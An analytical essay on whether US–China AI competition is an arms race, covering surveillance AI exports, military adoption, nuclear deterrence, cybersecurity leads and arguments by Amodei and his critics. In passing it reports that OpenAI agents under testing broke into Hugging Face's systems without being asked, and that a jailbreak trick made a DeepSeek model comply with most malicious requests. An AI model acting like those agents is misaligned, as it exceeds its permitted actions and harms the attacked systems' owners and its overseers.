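Governments of every kind buy surveillance AI. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 international surveillance AI deals between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Among the 100 largest economies, strong democracies made more than twice as many deals on average as other countries.

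| Average number of deals per importing country | All exporters | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 strong democracies | 18.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 52 weak democracies and autocracies | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Strong democracies are richer and buy more technology of most kinds, so the researchers adjusted for the size of economies and the distance between them, and compared surveillance AI with other advanced technology, such as robotics and genomics. After these adjustments, an autocracy or weak democracy is 3.8 percentage points less likely than a strong democracy to trade with a given exporter in other advanced technology, but only 0.5 points less likely in surveillance AI. The two groups are therefore about equally likely to buy surveillance AI from a given exporter. The researchers' conclusion that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance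 AI is true only relative to these countries' other purchases.

Governments differ much more in their choice of supplier. Autocracies and weak democracies are about 22 percentage points more likely than strong democracies to buy surveillance AI from China. Neither group is clearly more likely to buy it from the United States.

The timing of purchases is better evidence of what the buyers want, because a government that buys cameras mainly to manage traffic has no obvious reason to buy them in a year of protests. In autocracies and weak democracies, one standard deviation more unrest made a deal with China seven to ten percentage points more likely in the same year. The estimates are barely large enough to rule out chance with reasonable confidence. Strong democracies showed no such pattern, and neither did imports from the United States.

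The researchers then looked at elections, using an index that covers, for example, whether the opposition may run and whether the media are biased. Between the mid-2000s and about 2020, the index fell more in autocracies and weak democracies that had imported more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but it did not fall in strong democracies that had done the same. Beraja and colleagues think the imports and the decline may both result from a government's decision to tighten its control, and they do not say that the imports caused the decline. They found that such governments also bought more Chinese weapons in years of unrest.

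These results fit the critics' argument well, because imports of the same technology were associated with different political changes in different countries. But a record of a deal does not show how the police used the equipment. For example, a city may buy facial recognition to find drivers of stolen cars and never use it at a demonstration.

### What do law and courts change?

In August 2020 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully. The force's policies gave individual officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The judges did not ban the technology, and the force resumed using it after writing new policies. A resident of Heilongjiang could not have brought such a case to a court independent of the Communist Party.

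The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Since February 2025 it has barred the police from scanning faces live in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped person or preventing a terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority normally has to approve each use in advance.

Such laws limit whom the police may look for and give people a way to complain, but they leave the cameras and software in place. A government that later weakens its courts can therefore use the existing system for new purposes, which is one reason to worry about surveillance AI in weak democracies in particular. The legal rules are much better documented than their effects. To show how far courts change what officers do with the same software, researchers would need to compare searches, arrests and errors under different rules.

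### Which armies can use AI?

An army may want the same technology as its rival and still be unable to use it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz sets out a theory of *adoption capacity*, which argues that adopting a new way of fighting takes money for equipment and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Expensive innovations that fit existing habits should favour rich states, while cheap ones that upset those habits may favour newcomers, who have less to reorganise.

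In a 2020 talk summarised by the research firm NSI (2020), Horowitz said that the main obstacles to military innovation are often organisational rather than financial or technological. AI seems likely to follow this pattern. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which armies used in many ways, rather than to a specific weapon. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz worries that American companies will lead the world in AI breakthroughs while old bureaucracies and budgeting systems keep the US government from using those breakthroughs well. China might get the technology later but adopt it faster.

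*Engines of Power* puts less weight on the army and more on the economy behind it. It argues that general-purpose technologies affect military power slowly, through many separate innovations and higher overall productivity, and that they favour armed forces that can draw on a strong industrial base in the technology. If so, economic differences between countries matter for war as well, though they are a better guide to the next few decades than to the next few years. The United States and China both have a strong AI industry, so by this theory they differ more from most other countries than from each other.

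In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) explain why having the technology is not enough. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as whether a shape on a drone's video is a tank. Judgment means deciding how much the possible outcomes matter, such as how sure an officer must be before firing at a tank parked beside a hospital.

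AI makes prediction easier, which makes the data and judgment used with it more valuable. An army with excellent software will gain little if its data is poor or its officers don't know what their government wants.

How much AI helps depends on the task. In supply and administration, data are plentiful and the aims are clear, so AI can do much of the work. Intelligence analysts have plenty of data but face difficult judgments, so they need to work with AI. Automated targeting is dangerous when the aim is clear but the data are poor, because AI may identify the wrong people with high confidence. Strategy remains a job for people because the data are poor and the judgments are difficult.

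An enemy can also make the task harder. If software becomes good at spotting tanks, the enemy has a reason to hide them differently, feed the software false data or fight without tanks. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think AI could make wars longer and less decisive, although many people expect it to make them faster. Their central point in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) is that good data and clear judgment may be missing in war.

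Their essay predates AI agents, and they assumed that machines would mostly make predictions. Current models can also draft plans and apply written rules to new cases, so an army may need fewer skilled people than they expected. Their point about authority holds up better, because somebody has to decide how many civilian deaths a target is worth however capable the model is, and governments will decide this differently.

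### Machines and junior officers

If commanders can write down their judgment in advance, a single decision can govern thousands of cases, and AI concentrates power at the top. If they can't, someone on the spot has to judge each prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to be common in war. Junior soldiers would then have to understand the politics of an operation, recognize when the data are wrong, and know how to reprogram the system.

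On paper, American doctrine is better suited to delegating military decisions to AI. Under the US Army's principle of mission command, a senior officer sets the aim and leaves much of the method to subordinates. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" is open to broad interpretation, and the directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

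China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) belongs to the Communist Party, and political commissars share authority with its commanders. The official military press has complained for years that some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make decisions. The PLA might use AI to make up for weak junior officers and to keep decisions at the top. But the party may be unwilling to let machines act alone if it does not trust its officers to do so.

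Chinese military writing supports both possibilities. Chinese military writers expect "intelligentized" warfare to speed up decisions and want machines to help commanders keep up. But Sam Bresnick of CSET, who reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles in 2024, found that many defence experts doubted AI systems were trustworthy enough. They also worried about poor military data, weak sensors and networks, and the risk of escalation. Experts use these journals to debate, so the articles don't reliably show what commanders have ordered.

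Goldfarb and Lindsay ask whether the PLA has the technical skill, flexibility and experience to make AI work in wartime. Nobody can answer with much confidence, because China has not fought a major war since 1979. It's reasonable to expect the two forces to delegate differently, but the evidence comes from their doctrine and organisation, not from how their units use AI.

### One army, two sets of rules

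The war in Gaza provides more direct evidence that rules matter. In April 2024 the magazine *+972* published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with Lavender, a system that rated how likely Gazans were to belong to an armed group. They said the army had at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, a check of several hundred names found the system right about 90% of the time, and commanders then let officers adopt its lists with little further checking. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

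The officers said the army also accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war, whereas it had previously accepted none. The Israeli military disputed this account, saying that it did not use AI to identify terrorists and that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

If the officers were right, the technology changed little, but new orders made it far more deadly. The case also counts against a simple contrast between democracies and autocracies, because Israel has elections and independent courts, and its army could still loosen the rules within weeks.

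In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan fears that as AI speeds up targeting, human judgment will become a matter of procedure. She begins with an American strike that hit a girls' school in southern Iran and killed at least 157 people, most of them students. The death toll alone does not show what part AI played. The Israeli officers' accounts are stronger evidence for her concern because they describe how people used the system.

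### Is this an arms race?

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argued that there was no AI arms race but that military competition in AI was still dangerous. Countries might lose human control over weapons, and wars might speed up. Governments that believed they were in an arms race might cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. An earlier article in Foreign Affairs (2019) went further, arguing that the real danger for each country was rushing unsafe systems into use rather than falling behind.

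As part of his case, Scharre said in a podcast interview with Rodriguez that AI makes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget, and he described the contest with China as an "adoption competition". The Pentagon's request for the 2026 fiscal year included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, or 1.3% of a national defence budget of about $1 trillion. That figure is only a rough guide to AI spending, because most of the money was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and some AI spending was in other parts of the budget. China publishes its total defence budget but no figure for AI.

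AI's small share of military budgets is weaker evidence against an arms race than it seems, because software is cheap compared with ships, and armed forces can buy AI that private companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars developing. Huntington's definition of an arms race also depends on whether each side is reacting to the other, and a small budget item can grow quickly in response to a rival.

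Some American programmes respond directly to China. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. China displayed its own uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground robots at a parade in September 2025. "Arms race" is therefore a fair description of at least part of the development of autonomous weapons. The term fits poorly with software that schedules repairs or sorts intelligence reports, because an army would want such software even if it had no rival.

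Replicator also supports Horowitz's argument. The Pentagon wanted to race and had money and political support for the programme, but by the deadline it had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems, not thousands.

There is less evidence for Scharre's warning about safety. The Israeli officers described the kind of hasty checking he feared, but the cause was a war rather than fear of another country's AI. His warning is still plausible, because a government that expects a war soon may behave much like one already fighting.

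### Does differing use make it matter who leads?

Defenders of the race framing can use the same evidence to support their view. If governments use the same AI for different purposes, people have more reason to care which government leads. Countries that buy their AI from China might get products that Chinese firms developed for the police.

The surveillance studies partly support this. Chinese police contracts helped firms develop products and start exporting, and Chinese exports lean towards autocracies and weak democracies, while American ones do not. But when those countries imported American surveillance AI during unrest, their elections deteriorated about as much as when they imported Chinese AI, although this estimate is less certain. Beraja and colleagues conclude that governments seeking more control can buy from various countries, even if they mostly buy from China. The buyer's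 politics seem to matter at least as much as the seller's.

It is also unclear whether leading in frontier models would help. China became the largest exporter of surveillance AI while American companies led in most other AI, and a better American language model would not have made Chinese cameras less useful to autocrats. Leading countries have a more direct effect through what they allow their companies to sell. Of the 23 American companies in the export data, IBM, Microsoft and Google had voluntarily restricted such sales, the first in 2018. In a newspaper commentary, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) call for regulation that lets facial recognition spread without helping governments become more autocratic. A country could adopt such export rules whether or not it was ahead in AI.

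The defenders' argument is stronger for war, where a country can't protect itself from an enemy's AI by declining to buy it. Even so, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects AI's general-purpose character to limit the advantage of being first in most uses. A lead of a few months in models helps little when an army takes years to change its training. The same lead would matter a great deal if AI could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, because other countries' courts, voters and armies could then do little about how that government used it.

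## What do defenders of the race framing answer?

Defenders of the race framing disagree about whether AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage. Some think it could, and that the first country to build sufficiently capable AI would gain a permanent advantage. Others doubt this or don't rely on it. They argue that the framing holds because the United States and China are rivals and AI affects what each can do to the other.

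### How could a short lead become decisive?

President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. RealClearPolicy's *The AI Arms Race* (2026) supports this view by crediting the atomic bomb with America's victory in the Second World War and better bombs with its victory in the Cold War. This history is shaky, since Germany surrendered two months before the first nuclear test. The commentary concedes that the AI race is "dramatically more complicated", because economies are now much more interconnected.

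A better argument starts from AI that speeds up AI research. It has four premises, and the conclusion fails if any of them is false:

1. AI can do most of the work of AI research.
2. Progress then becomes much faster.
3. Rivals cannot copy the results before the leader has used them.
4. The leader can turn better AI into power over its rivals, including those with nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), thinks the first premise is starting to come true. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies.

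Writing code is only part of research, however. RAND's *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) reports that AI systems are beginning to propose hypotheses, run experiments and write up results with little human help. But they do best when a machine can check the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A new training method is harder to check, because a laboratory may have to train a large model to find out whether the method works.

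The second premise is less certain. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they think it is less clear how much this would speed up improvements in AI itself.

The speed matters because it determines how much a lead is worth. Suppose two countries follow the same path, with the leader *L* months ahead, and capability on some scale doubles every *D* months. Then

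leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(*L* ÷ *D*).

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage with a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

Fist and colleagues put the current doubling time at seven months for software development and five for cybersecurity, so the first row is close to the present. If AI research sped up sixfold, a six-month lead would give the leading country a score 64 times higher than the other's. That need not mean 64 times as much military power, but it helps explain why someone who expects such a speed-up would worry about a six-month lead.

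In every row, though, the follower reaches the leader's present level six months later. Faster progress widens the gap but doesn't make it last longer. The leader would have to use its advantage within those six months, or stop the follower from taking the same path.

A shortage of chips might stop the follower. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that laboratories need a great deal of computing power to discover better algorithms. More chips therefore lead to better algorithms as well as larger models, and AI that does research will strengthen this effect. But if AI systems have to wait for chips to run their experiments, research cannot speed up as much as the number of these systems suggests, so the same shortage that is a reason to expect a lasting American lead is also a reason to doubt a sudden one.

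### Can rivals copy fast enough?

Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who worked with American companies in China for decades, disputes the third premise. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years and that software is much harder to guard than nuclear material. He adds that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank to two or three months while Washington was tightening its export controls.

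One method of copying is *distillation*, in which a laboratory trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Mahmood told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese companies use it to make near-frontier models without paying for the innovation. He cited a memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and others of doing so. Anthropic thinks that distillation and smuggled chips explain why Chinese laboratories have kept up, and that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both. The narrowing gap shows that the controls, as Washington has enforced them, have not kept China far behind, but it isn't evidence of what stricter enforcement would do.

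Defenders can also reply that distillation only works on a model that outsiders can query. A laboratory could keep its best model private and use it only for research, so that rivals would have to steal it or make the same discoveries themselves. But the laboratory would lose sales that help pay for its chips, and outsiders might still get access to the model. Graylin cites reports that unauthorised people gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners.

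The American nuclear monopoly also suggests limits to what a temporary lead can achieve. While only the United States had the bomb, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. Defenders might answer that America had few bombs at first, whereas a laboratory can run as many copies of a model as its chips allow. That difference is real, but American leaders were also unwilling to start another war to prevent these events, and better technology would not necessarily have changed their minds.

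### Would AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

The fourth premise looks the weakest. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection edited with the University of Pennsylvania, includes a debate about how AGI would affect relations between nuclear powers. In it, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country destroy all of a well-prepared enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or block every missile fired in return.

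Nobody could test such an attack under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move weapons at random, keep its computers off any network, or find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a country whose AGI had given it huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Graylin similarly thinks the leader's advantage could disappear within weeks or months unless the leader was willing to use untested AI in an all-out surprise attack.

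Fearon's argument holds much better for China and the United States against each other than for other countries. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the others would have to rely on allies. AGI might therefore let its holder dominate most of the world without dominating its main rival. That falls short of a decisive strategic advantage as the term is usually defined, but the distinction would do little to reassure most countries.

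The argument also assumes that the winner would control what it had built. Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, asks why anyone should assume this if AI becomes powerful enough to sweep aside factories, alliances and armies. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accuses Amodei of imagining a technological revolution that leaves politics unchanged. Some people who want America to compete hard share the worry about control. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon AI official, told Congress that America should out-compete China commercially and militarily, but he also said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that the two countries might need a treaty.

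Belief in a decisive advantage could be dangerous even if it is false. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AGI. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might attack first. Defenders can therefore say that a contest is real if both governments believe the winner would gain a decisive advantage. This shows that governments may act as if they are in a race, but it gives no reason to think that either would gain that advantage.

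On present evidence, AI has begun to speed up its own development. But the case for a finish line depends on several further steps, and nuclear deterrence is a strong reason to doubt the last one.

### What are a few months worth in cybersecurity?

Defenders of the race framing argue that even a temporary lead matters if the leader can do enough damage with it. Their best example is cybersecurity. A flaw in a program is useful to an attacker until the owner repairs it, so whoever finds it first can fix it or exploit it.

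Anthropic says Mythos Preview can find flaws by itself and chain them, combining several to let an attacker in. The makers of the web browser Firefox had access to the model, and Anthropic says they fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. Anthropic sells the model, and a count of bugs does not show how many were serious. But other firms have had similar successes. RAND reports that two cybersecurity companies used AI to find flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of the world's websites.

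AI models can attack computer systems as well as inspect them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Amodei stresses that nobody had asked them to attack it. Amodei, who is arguing for a slowdown, fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

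Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* that six to nine months with superior cyber capabilities "really matters" for national security. To see why it might, suppose a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in a country's hospitals, banks and power stations, and the owners can repair 150 a month. If a hostile government gets an equally good model after six months, 100 flaws remain, compared with 700 if it gets one after two months.

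Now suppose the owners repair only 20 a month. After two months 960 flaws remain, and after six months 880, so the longer lead has hardly helped. A few months of superior AI are valuable to a country that can act on what the model finds. Even in cybersecurity, then, the national conditions described earlier affect the value of a lead.

Graylin thinks such advantages are too brief to matter much. He points to tests in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, did as well as Mythos at cybersecurity. But GPT-5.5 is American too, so this shows one American company catching up with another. Still, an American company that sells its model openly may give foreign attackers much the same capability, so a country can only have this kind of lead if its companies restrict access to their models.

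Defenders of computer systems do not always need the best model either. In a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) discussion, Sebastian Mallaby said that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate an attack in July. The case shows that a company in the leading country may get useful protection from a rival country's model. It doesn't refute Chhabra, because investigating an attack is a different task from discovering unknown flaws.

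### Furman's faster car

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, thinks the best model will matter to fewer and fewer people. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, he compares frontier laboratories to makers of ever faster cars. A racing driver cares whether a car can do 400 or 500 miles an hour, he says, but for everyone else even the difference between 100 and 500 is irrelevant.

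A shop that wants AI to answer routine emails gains little from a model that can also prove new theorems. Furman thinks more and more users will manage with models well short of the best. He sees no finish line, and notes that investors are valuing AI companies as if one of them will dominate the market the way Google dominated search.

Furman names cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research as exceptions, so he and Chhabra largely agree about the case defenders care about most. Few users may need the best model, but if they include intelligence agencies and the engineers who protect a power grid, everyone else has an interest in how well they do. Furman's argument is much stronger against the claim that leading in frontier models will make the whole economy richer.

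Furman's comparison would fail if better models kept making new things possible for ordinary users. A faster car still only takes its driver along a road, but a model that could run a small firm's accounts without supervision would be a different product from one that helps with emails. A useful test would be the share of customers who pay extra for the newest model, which should fall as cheaper models improve if Furman is right.

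### Would very capable AI make national conditions matter less?

Some defenders answer the argument from national conditions by saying that AI will soon supply the missing skills and organisation. Anthropic expects AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a data center", which could do the work of engineers that a country has not trained. It also argues that new military capabilities will spread quickly, and that a government controlling a model with a new skill in targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drones could deploy it "in weeks, not years".

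This is most plausible for tasks that happen entirely on computers. A model that can find a flaw, write a program to exploit it and run that program may need little from the institution around it. But Bauschard points out that for drones, someone still has to mine the minerals, build the factories, produce the energy and train the units. AI may help with each of these jobs, but its advice doesn't replace the physical work.

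Armies have also adopted new models much more slowly than Anthropic's phrase suggests. Graylin says that approval for the most sensitive American military systems can take over 12 months. He cites reports that American forces planned their 2026 operations in Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old and far behind the best American models.

Defenders can fairly answer that a government can change its approval procedures. Chinese agencies have far fewer such delays, according to Graylin. A government losing a war would probably approve models faster, although it would have tested them less. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are good enough, the advantage shifts to speed of deployment, operational data, links with command systems and the willingness to use AI in real work. Most of these are national conditions that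 a better model would not automatically supply.

One of Anthropic's own two scenarios for 2028 supports the critics here. In it, Chinese models are slightly less capable than American ones, but China adopts them so much faster in its economy and armed forces that the balance of power shifts in its favour. Anthropic expects AI to be transformative by then, so the scenario implies that national conditions could still outweigh a better model even when AI is very capable.

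Amodei is also impatient for governments to move faster. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. The comparison is strange, though, for a world in which a better model can be put to use in weeks.

The defenders' forecast could still come true, since agents that can reorganise an office are very new, but Microsoft's figures show no sign of it yet. If the time between a model's release and its routine use fell, especially in places with few engineers, that would be good evidence that AI was starting to supply the missing conditions.

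### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

*We Must Pace the Frontier* mainly argues for *pacing*, or slowing the development of frontier models so that safety work can keep up. But Amodei also wants democracies to stay ahead of China while they slow down. He writes that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", in a passage Bauschard quotes at length.

He gives two reasons. The first is that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would take risks with the control of AI that American companies are careful to avoid. The second is that even without an accident, those projects could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

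Amodei therefore wants the American lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He favours refusing to sell China advanced chips, cracking down on smuggling and stopping unauthorised distillation. He believes these measures could widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years, which he calls the period when AI becomes most important geopolitically.

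Anthropic's paper adds that authoritarian rulers have always depended on people to watch and punish others, and that those people can refuse. Powerful AI might remove that dependence. The paper also argues that the countries where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules and norms for everyone else.

The point about human enforcers is serious. But, as with facial recognition, an American lead would do little for people in Xinjiang unless it also kept fairly good models from the Chinese police, which is much harder than staying ahead.

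A country gains influence over rules and norms when many other countries use its products. In Anthropic's less favourable scenario, China gains influence in poorer countries without leading at the frontier, by winning customers there with older chips and second-rate models that are cheap and good enough. So a government worried about norms has reason to care about price and availability at least as much as about having the best model.

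### Are American laboratories safer?

Some evidence supports Amodei's claim that Chinese projects take more risks. Anthropic cites a 2025 count in which only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. It also cites a US government test that used a common trick for getting around a model's safeguards. One version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

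These figures measure protection against misuse. They are less relevant to Amodei's main fear, that people will lose control of AI, and his essay weakens his comparison on that subject. Its main example of dangerous AI is the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, and he writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. American companies may well be more careful than Chinese ones, but they have not prevented these risks as reliably as he suggests in his argument about China.

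Bauschard agrees that democracies need strong cyber defences and military technology, and that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But he objects to assuming that if China leads, it will dominate. He asks which capability China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A Chinese system that could disable American weapons, with no American defence against it, would be a grave danger, but a model that did slightly better on a test until the next American release would not be.

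He also asks how Beijing would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants America to have. Washington might see it as a margin of safety, but Beijing might conclude that it had one last chance to act, perhaps against Taiwan. Amodei can reply that a Chinese lead would present Washington with the same problem. That is true, but it implies that any large lead is dangerous, whichever country holds it.

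### Who benefits from the argument?

Many critics point to Amodei's commercial interests. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes he is sincere but thinks his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which is ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University similarly argues that cheap, open Chinese models are taking customers from companies like Anthropic, so restrictions on China would protect Anthropic's business.

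*Global Times* is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest, but Americans have made a similar complaint about the whole industry. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the threat from China to argue for military contracts and lighter regulation, though it acknowledges that some of them sincerely believe in the threat.

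A commercial motive doesn't make an argument false, but it matters here because several of the facts the argument relies on, such as what Mythos can do and how far America is ahead, come from Anthropic itself.

Karpf's more important point is about who would hold the lead, since a lead held by companies in a democracy is not the same as democratic control of AI. As a first step, Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with access like employees have, and he compares them to the supervisors who work on site at some banks. Karpf answers that bank supervision works because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on a company's permission, and who could earn far more by joining it, are unlikely to restrain it for long. Amodei does call on governments to require other companies to accept such evaluators, which partly answers the objection.

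Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Global Times, sees a contradiction between asking China to cooperate and trying to slow it down. China's foreign ministry called such talk "fearmongering", according to *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (The Korea Times, 2026). Lorenzo Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, is more sympathetic to Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, but in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* he doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it a grave danger. He suggests talking about what both sides stand to lose.

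Anthropic argues that cooperation is most likely when America has a large lead, because the lead gives it more leverage. The Cold War offers little support for this. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union refused. The first agreements to limit strategic weapons came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. One case can't settle the matter, but it suggests that a country far behind may prefer to catch up before it makes a deal.

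### Rivalry without a finish line

A more cautious defender can drop the claim that the race has a finish line and still argue that countries are rivals. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, calls competition with China in advanced industries "win-lose". When Chinese firms gain market share, firms in allied countries lose it and sometimes leave the market. ITIF gives solar panels and shipbuilding as examples.

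Market shares add up to 100%, so one country's gain in share is another's loss, but a country's sales can grow even as its share falls. If American firms' share of a market falls from 60% to 40% while the market doubles from $100 billion to $200 billion, their sales rise from $60 billion to $80 billion. The customers may be better off too. ITIF's case is therefore stronger for industries that a country would need in a war, because what matters there is whether it can still make the product at all.

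There is good evidence that the US and Chinese governments see themselves as rivals in AI. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the US State Department under President Biden, told NDTV that both regard AI as one of the most important areas of strategic competition, if not the most important. The Korea Times reports that a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations", meaning the United States, of using their advantages in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere. Remler adds that leaders have to weigh AI against their other concerns, from war in Iran to supplies of rare earths, the metals that missile and drone makers need from China.

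Kahl and Mitre offer the best-known amended version of the race framing. They think the picture of a sprint to AGI is dangerously incomplete, and they replace it with five races:

- **Innovation.** American companies have a narrow lead in the most capable models, but Chinese ones are only months behind.
- **National security.** Armed forces and intelligence agencies have to put new models to use. American agencies do not get them early enough and buy them slowly.
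- **The economy.** China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has "dark factories" that run without workers, while America is stronger in software.
- **The world's technology.** Each country wants others to use its chips, data centres, models and standards. American companies concentrate on rich customers, which leaves room for China elsewhere.
- **The bottom.** Both countries may neglect safety in their hurry. This is a race to avoid.

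On the first race, Kahl and Mitre write that being first "may not prove decisive" as frontier models become easier to obtain. They fear that the United States could win that race but lose the broader contest. Their view answers several objections by accepting that there are several tracks, that use matters as well as invention, and that haste can be dangerous.

The drawback is that "race" comes to mean several things. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that America would be winning if 80% of the world used its technology. That is a target for market share, and a country could reach it after starting late. Anthropic acknowledges that "race" can give the false impression of a finish line, and prefers to speak of a continuing contest on four fronts: the models themselves, domestic adoption, worldwide distribution, and political stability while the economy changes.

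### Turning a lead into security

If the contest never ends, it is harder to explain why anyone should hurry. RAND's December 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs* explains the urgency by predicting that most AI-driven discoveries will come from private firms and academic researchers and will spread quickly to America's rivals. Washington would have only the time before a discovery spreads to turn it into something that lasts. The article calls leading at the frontier "essential but insufficient".

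The article therefore wants the government to build what it calls a conversion machine. Officials would have to anticipate a breakthrough, judge what it means for security, turn it into a capability and put that into service before rivals do. On this account there are many short races, each of which begins with a discovery and ends when the other side has it too, so urgency no longer depends on a single moment of victory.

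This argument is better than the comparison with the atomic bomb because it accounts for rivals copying a discovery. But it depends on the military using the discovery before they do. If a rival can reproduce it in six months and the Pentagon needs 12 months to approve the software, the advantage is gone before the military can use it. Faster invention would not solve that problem, and Washington might do better to spend its next dollar on testing and training than on another data centre.

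The article calls frontier leadership essential, but its argument does not quite establish that. If discoveries spread quickly, a country close behind the leader could convert them too, and one with better institutions might do so first. Being first gives a country extra time, and how much that time matters depends on how much of the conversion the country can finish before the discovery spreads. This will differ between a software repair that takes a week and a new weapon that takes years.

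### Which objections survive?

The critics' objections do much more damage to a defender who expects one decisive victory than to one who only believes in rivalry.

| Objection | If the defender needs a finish line | If the defender needs only rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| AI development has no end point | Very damaging, unless self-improving AI creates one | Harmless |
| Rivals copy quickly | Very damaging, unless the leader can act within months | Makes each lead worth less |
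| Few users need the best model | Harmless if those few decide a war | A reason to spend less on the frontier and more on use |
| National conditions decide what a country gains | Damaging until AI can replace skills and institutions | Harmless, since adoption becomes part of the contest |
| The two countries have different goals | Weak, since a rival's weapon matters even to a country that never wanted one | Damaging wherever the goals do not overlap |

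Trump's remark belongs in the middle column, and Kahl and Mitre's argument in the right-hand one. Dropping the claim that the race has a finish line makes the defence much easier to believe, but it also removes the best reason for treating every month as critical. Someone who expects a contest lasting decades can't also claim that a short delay would lose it, except in fields where damage can happen quickly, such as cybersecurity.

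Anthropic and Amodei try to take a middle position. Anthropic says there is no finish line but describes a chance to "lock in" a lead by 2028, and Amodei thinks the next three to five years matter most. Their position is coherent if a country's gains in those years last, for instance because other countries build their economies on its chips and find it expensive to switch. It would be much less convincing if customers changed suppliers easily, and Graylin cites data from Cursor, a programming tool, showing that the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025.

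Some defenders argue that rivalry alone is enough to make AI development a race. Their case depends largely on whether the United States and China are in an existential struggle, as the Lowy Institute's article suggests. If the two countries are competing mainly for customers and influence, the one that comes second can try again with the next model.

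## Would a country that slowed down lose its lead?

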